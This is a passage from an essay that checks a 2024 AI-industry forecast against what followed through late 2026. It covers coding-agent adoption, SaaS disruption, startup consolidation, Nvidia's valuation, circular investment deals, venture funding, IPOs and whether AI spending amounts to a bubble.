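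The two studies are compatible because a merged pull request is only an intermediate step. A company can double its pull requests without doubling the number of features that customers notice, and customers can ignore the new features.

Something similar may explain why profits have lagged. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Just 6% both put the effect at 5% of profit or more and called AI's value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how they do some of their work, compared with a quarter of everyone else. That fits the idea of bottlenecks, though successful companies may simply have more time and money to redesign work. Turck's question about the return on AI still has no good general answer.

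### Agents

Turck wrote that every few months the AI world went crazy for a new agent, a product that was supposed to carry out whole tasks by itself. He thought the excitement was premature because models were too brittle and unpredictable and had too little memory. But he expected agents to be "particularly exciting" over the next year or two, or until about April 2026.

He was right that it was too early. In October 2025, a year and a half after the essay, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design and architecture, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so most of the progress on this kind of work came after Turck's two years.

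Coding agents came into use sooner. At the company He et al. studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI's work rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was correct, since coding agents became "exciting" in time, though that is a low standard.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from large organizations were scaling AI agents in at least one function in mid-2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

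### Did AI kill SaaS?

Turck described two ways AI might destroy the software subscription business. In one, AI makes coding so cheap that a company can have a few average developers build its own version of a product and stop paying the vendor. In the other, a single AI system runs the whole company through agents, so the company no longer needs separate programs for sales, finance and personnel. He judged both to be "somewhat far away" and thought it more likely that vendors would build AI into their existing products.

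In a follow-up post, *Is SaaS dead?*, Turck tried to explain why software stocks had been falling. He wrote that companies were paying for AI by cutting other software budgets, and that some customers felt they could or should build specialized programs themselves. He expected this to pass. Customers would discover that building is "a headache," OpenAI and Microsoft wouldn't bother to make hundreds of niche products, and both old and new software companies would slowly rebuild themselves around AI.

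Customers have not yet lost interest in building their own software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Among technology companies the figure was 41%. A company that skipped only a scheduling tool would count, even if it kept renting its accounting system. But the trend runs against Turck's expectation that enthusiasm for building will fade. Van der Veken comments in the survey report that leaders who used to look for outside partners are now asking what they need to build AI tools themselves.

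Investors took the threat seriously. In early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal, sales and finance work, software, financial and data companies lost about $285 billion in market value in a one-day sell-off. But ServiceNow's revenue had grown by about 21% in 2025, and Salesforce's had grown by about 10% in the year to January 2026, partly through an acquisition. Subscriptions often run for several years, though, so a loss of customers would be slow to show up in revenue.

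Vendors can also use the same tools as their customers to add features faster. The company that doubled its pull requests in He and colleagues' study, for example, sells software by subscription. Vendors also handle security, repairs and legal compliance, which customers would have to take on if they built a replacement.

Turck was right that vendors would build AI into their products, as Salesforce did with its Agentforce line. It is still unclear whether they can keep charging as much for those products and whether, as he claimed, customers will tire of building their own.

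### Thick wrappers

Turck's recipe for a lasting wrapper was to address a narrow problem, do technical work on the models, and tie the product closely into customers' work. Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, fits it well. Cursor first relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October 2025 Anysphere added Composer, its own coding model. The next month, the company announced more than $1 billion in annualized revenue and a $29.3 billion valuation.

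That is impressive for a wrapper, but the company He and colleagues studied, which began using Cursor in February 2025, retired it a year later. Anthropic's Claude Code had arrived around the time of the order to double output and quickly become the dominant tool. This is one customer, and others may have gone the other way, but it shows a danger that Turck underrated. Turck warned startups that broad products risked falling into the "kill zone" of the big technology companies. Cursor had picked a narrow problem, yet Anthropic, its own supplier, still competed with it.

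Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, has had less trouble of that kind, perhaps because law is a smaller market than coding. It passed $100 million in annualized revenue in August 2025. But its experience raises doubts about the technical part of Turck's recipe. Harvey had worked with OpenAI on a custom legal model, but in May 2025 it reported that seven general-purpose models beat its original system on Harvey's own legal test. If that is typical, wrappers get more lasting protection from customers' habits and documents than from work on the models. Thick wrappers can grow large, but it is still unclear whether they last.

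### The data tools merge

In the modern data stack, each step around a data warehouse such as Snowflake had its own specialist product. For example, Fivetran moves data into the warehouse, dbt reshapes it there, and Looker turns it into charts.

Turck wrote that by 2024, finance departments had lost patience with paying for and integrating so many products, and generative AI had taken the attention of executives and investors. He predicted that the industry would "finally see some consolidation," that many startups would run out of cash without making headlines, and that the bigger companies would keep building or buying more functions.

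The mergers happened, but the largest came in 2025, a year later than Turck had suggested. Fivetran bought Census, which sends data from the warehouse back out to business applications, and then Tobiko Data, a rival of dbt Labs. In October 2025, Fivetran agreed to merge with dbt Labs, which would combine two of the best-known companies in the stack. Salesforce bought the older data company Informatica for about $8 billion, and in December IBM agreed to pay $11 billion for Confluent, whose software moves data between systems as events happen. Databricks spent about $1 billion each on Tabular in 2024 and Neon in 2025.

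Turck named four categories that became overcrowded within a year or two: data catalogs, data observability (tools that check for faulty data), ETL (tools that load data into the warehouse) and reverse ETL (tools that send it back out). Buyers have since acquired companies in each. Besides Fivetran's purchases, ServiceNow agreed to buy the catalog company data.world, and Datadog bought Metaplane, an observability startup.

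The forecasts of consolidation and bigger platforms came true. The forecast of quiet failures is harder to judge because startups that close without headlines are difficult to count.

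## Was the spending on chips and startups a bubble, as the essay feared?

Turck counted three AI hype cycles in about a decade. The first, from 2013 to 2015, followed a breakthrough in image recognition, and the second, around 2017 and 2018, came with a craze for chatbots. The third began with ChatGPT in November 2022, and it felt like a bubble to him partly because venture capitalists had a lot of uninvested money and little else in technology to spend it on. He saw them paying "eye-watering valuations for very young companies," as they had when interest rates were near zero.

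Turck did not say how large a blowback he expected or when it would come. Technology stocks have a bad month in most years, so that forecast is too vague to score. His remarks about particular deals and companies are easier to check.

### How one sum can count twice

Turck worried that compute-for-equity deals could involve round-tripping, in which a company invests money that comes back to it as sales. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) uses a broader term, circular deals, for when a company invests in a business that then becomes a big customer.

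In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI startup, $250 million in cash and $750 million in computing credit. The startup announces a $1 billion funding round. Over the next two years it uses up the credit, and the cloud company reports $750 million in revenue. The same $750 million has been counted as both investment and revenue, and no outside customer has paid anything.

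This isn't necessarily deceptive, since the startup gets real computing and the cloud company gets real shares. The deal works out if the startup's own customers eventually pay enough. If they don't, the cloud company's shares in the startup lose value just as the startup stops buying computing. According to Francis's online map of such deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, the International Monetary Fund calls this "wrong-way risk."

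Turck complained in 2024 that outsiders didn't fully understand these arrangements and that companies didn't fully disclose them. Two years later the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also said that the terms were often poorly disclosed, and that companies might pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026).

### Nvidia's value

Nvidia was worth $2.2 trillion when Turck predicted that it might come under pressure in the short to medium term. Its shares fell 10% soon afterward, on April 19, 2024, which cut its value to about $1.9 trillion. But it passed $3 trillion that June.

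The next scare came from DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model made investors wonder whether AI needed so many chips. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value on January 27, 2025, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. It still ended the day at about $2.9 trillion, well above its value when the essay came out, and it reached $5 trillion in October 2025. Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* notes that at the start of 2026, Nvidia's value exceeded the yearly output of every country except the United States and China.

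Nvidia's worst fall came in November 2026. Its board opened an investigation into whether Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had exposed the company to foreign intelligence through a relationship. Huang resigned, although MarketWatch was describing him as chief executive again by December 4. Nvidia lost more than $400 billion in two days, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026). By November 20 the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, their longest losing streak since 2008, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). By November 28 they had lost 26% for the month. They fell another 7.8% on December 4, when Nvidia delayed its quarterly report and admitted to "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*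 (2026).

These percentages suggest a value of about $3 trillion in early December, roughly a third more than in March 2024. Turck's short-term forecast was wrong. Despite sharp drops, anyone who sold on his advice would have missed a doubling within two years. He had also expected the pressure to come from the end of the chip shortage, but the April 2024 drop happened while chips were still scarce, and much of the 2026 fall had to do with Nvidia's management. Francis notes that Nvidia fell 4.3% on November 9 while other chip stocks rose.

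But management can't explain all of it. *'I Personally Don't Want to Lose Babe Ruth,' Trump Says* (Moadel, 2026) traced the selling on the morning of December 4 to one of the AI industry's biggest customers. Shares of AMD and Broadcom, two other chip companies, also fell.

It is too early to judge the second half of the forecast, an "incredibly bright" long term for makers of AI chips, but it looks good so far. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). That comes to about $116 billion, compared with $22 billion in the last quarter before the essay.

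### Capital spending and computing capacity

Turck asked whether the world was at the start of a long boom in computing or was building far too many chips, "in a way that's sure to lead to a big crash." The three big cloud companies bet on the boom. The table shows what they spent on property and equipment, according to their annual reports, and the spending plans they announced in February 2026.

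| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $53 billion | $83 billion | about $130 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $32 billion | $53 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Microsoft (years ending in June) | $28 billion | $44 billion | $65 billion | no total given |

The combined figure rose about two and a half times in two years. Not all of it went to AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses, but Microsoft's total leaves out a lot of leased equipment.

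Chips also get better each year, so computing capacity has grown faster than spending. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, it estimated that the total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a pace it expects to slow.

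These figures can't settle Turck's question, because a boom and an overbuilt market look the same until demand falls short. The consulting firm Bain estimates, in a figure quoted by Francis, that AI would have to bring in $6 trillion a year by 2031 to support the construction, while today's uses could reach $1.2 to $1.8 trillion. The rest would have to come from products that barely exist. Forecasts that far ahead are guesses, though most forecasts of AI revenue so far have been too low.

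### The circular deals of 2025 and 2026

When Turck wrote, the main compute-for-equity deals were Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Those investments now look small next to later deals. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025), citing Bloomberg, recounts that Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling new data centers with Nvidia's chips. The next month, AMD offered OpenAI a stake in itself, letting it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it installs AMD's chips. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

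Many of the announced amounts later shrank. Nvidia's $100 billion became a $30 billion investment in early 2026, in a round to which Amazon pledged up to $50 billion. Francis writes that in July 2026 the press reported $600 billion of financing between Nvidia and OpenAI. The contract signed in August was a guarantee worth up to $105 billion. Adding up the announcements therefore overstates how much money has moved.

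Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* ("What are AI circular deals?"), traces one sum through such a deal. On October 1, 2026, the Japanese investor SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion that it had raised by selling bonds. OpenAI spends such money on data center rent, which goes to an energy company tied to SoftBank, and on chips from Nvidia. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed OpenAI's obligations for a data center site in Ohio, where Nvidia is the only chip supplier.

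According to Lee, the BIS measured how common this is by studying 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies. It found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies. That widely reported figure includes investments between companies that sold each other nothing. By value, 46.4% of the investments between AI companies also involved a supply relationship. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about a quarter of all the money was circular in the sense that worried Turck. By number, only 16.1% of the investments between AI companies involved a supply relationship, so the circular ones were larger on average.

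Critics point to the telecom bust of 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent phone companies the money to buy their equipment, reported the sales as revenue, and then lost the money when those customers failed. Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's exposure to its customers was 2.8 times as large, relative to revenue, as Lucent's had been. Foroohar (2026) compares Nvidia's financing to a Jenga tower in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*. The economist Dean Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to "fall off sharply" under a chief executive less willing to finance customers. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, Baker (2026) makes a similar case about Amazon, which put $8 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026 while selling it computing power. Baker concedes that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that is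 also a customer, but he argues that sales a company pays for itself aren't profitable.

Huang replied in September 2026 that Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back," which implies that most of what customers spend on its chips comes from elsewhere. The numbers partly support him. Lee puts Nvidia's stakes in other companies at $93.9 billion in July 2026, up from $35.1 billion six months earlier, while Francis gives $99 billion. Either figure is close to the $96.2 billion Nvidia took in that quarter alone, and some of the increase may come from rising share prices instead of new money. Tunguz adds that Nvidia's top customers had $451 billion in operating cash flow in 2024, whereas many of Lucent's customers had no such business to fall back on.

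That defense works well for Microsoft or Google, but less well for the AI developers. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, against revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter, according to Francis. About half falls due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that it might be able to pay this, but its current revenue wouldn't cover it.

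### Startup funding

Turck reported that venture funding fell 42% in 2023, to $248.4 billion, and that AI was the main exception. Crunchbase, which tracks startups and counts somewhat more deals than Turck's figure does, put the 2023 total at about $285 billion. Its totals, as counted at the end of each period, were about $314 billion for 2024, $425 billion for 2025, and $300 billion for the first three months of 2026. AI's share of funding rose from about a third in 2024 to half in 2025 and 80% in early 2026.

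Venture funding is even more concentrated than when Turck complained about it. In the first quarter of 2026, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the robotaxi company Waymo) received nearly two-thirds of the world's venture funding. Corporations also remain central to AI investment. Turck named Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as the most active AI investors of 2023. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Google and Nvidia were among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside its public offering.

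OpenAI's valuation rose from the $86 billion Turck listed to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic's rose from $18.4 billion to $1.5 trillion, about 80 times as much. Avoiding these two companies in 2024 for fear of a bubble would have been an expensive mistake, though avoiding Inflection, then valued at $4 billion, would not.

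Turck also asked whether venture capital was too small for AI or too big. For companies that train frontier models, it was too small. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, raised $15 billion across its new funds in January 2026. Anthropic's public offering and the sale of stock to its partners brought in $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The opposite worry was that tiny companies would reach $100 million in revenue without needing investors. Some companies point that way, such as Base44, an app-building tool with one owner and a handful of staff, which Wix bought for $80 million in 2025. Such companies are still too rare to threaten the venture business.

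Turck was right that the money wouldn't stop "anytime soon," but one sign he cited was a reported $40 billion Saudi fund for AI, to be run with American venture firms. That fund does not seem to have appeared in the form reported. Saudi Arabia instead set up its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025.

### Acquisitions and stock market listings

Turck asked whether 2024 would be "the year of AI M&A" and thought that bigger companies might buy young startups mainly for their staff. Bigger companies did hire startups' staff, but often without buying the company. This happened with the leaders of Inflection and Adept, and in August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot startup, and hire its founders. Such a deal gets the buyer most of what it wants and may attract less attention from antitrust regulators, who Turck had noted were strict.

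Much larger deals of this kind came a year later. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. That December Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders. Turck had listed Groq among the startups trying to compete with Nvidia, and Scale AI among those that might soon go public. There were many hiring deals in 2024, but 2025 better fits the year he was asking about.

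He also called it an "intriguing question" how OpenAI and Anthropic would approach the stock market. Anthropic listed first, announcing on November 18 that it had priced its shares at $83, above the range it had first suggested (Anthropic, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed 17% higher on the first day, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. The shares sank to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Given these swings, investors evidently haven't settled on what the company is worth.

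OpenAI has had a harder time. In September it wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion and delayed its listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Even the lower valuation is more than 14 times the one in Turck's essay.

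### Railroads or 1999

By October 2025, Turck had come to accept the word "bubble." He and Kabeer wrote in the 2025 edition that bubbles can be silly but "also finance railroads." They thought "this isn't 1999" because revenue was real and often growing fast, but they also thought demand would have to arrive "in a big way."

A year later, investors lost some of their confidence. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, its worst day since April 2025. It regained about two-thirds of that loss within two sessions, by Francis's account, and then lost it again. On December 4 it closed at 24,187, about an eighth below its October record, according to the news agency Xinhua. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Still, the Nasdaq was slightly higher than a year earlier, whereas after the dot-com peak in 2000 it lost more than three-quarters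 of its value.

The best case against the boom concerns its financing, and it holds even if the technology succeeds. The fund company GSFM (2026) argues that railroads, electricity and the internet all lasted, but the investors who paid for them too early went broke, and that AI is heading the same way. Borrowing has made this more dangerous, because losses on debt can spread to banks and other lenders, while losses on shares fall mainly on shareholders. Lee cites a Morgan Stanley count of about $450 billion in AI-related bonds by early September 2026, twice the total for all of 2025. In June the BIS warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

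The best argument for the boom is that customers keep buying. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, and Nvidia's sales doubled in the same quarter that its shares began to slide. Some people would welcome even a real bubble. The investor and writer Byrne Hobart argues that a bubble gets chipmakers, power companies and builders to expand at the same time, when none of them would risk it alone. Duke University notes that the fiber-optic cable laid in the 1990s ruined many of its backers but made internet access cheap for everyone who came later.

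The railroad comparison is weakened, though, by how quickly chips age. Track and cable stay useful for decades, while an AI chip may be outdated in about five years. A bust would leave behind buildings, power lines and trained engineers, but much of the money has gone into the chips. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Hobart has a different worry, that investors would refuse to invest in AI for years afterward. Mark Zuckerberg could start Facebook in a dorm room while investors were still avoiding the internet, but nobody can train a frontier model that way.

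It is still unclear whether this was a bubble. Spring 2024 prices were not too high for the companies that mattered most, since Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are all worth more now, even after the autumn's losses. The prices and debts of 2026 are a much bigger bet, and they depend on whether AI developers can pay their computing bills from customer revenue before their suppliers and lenders lose patience.
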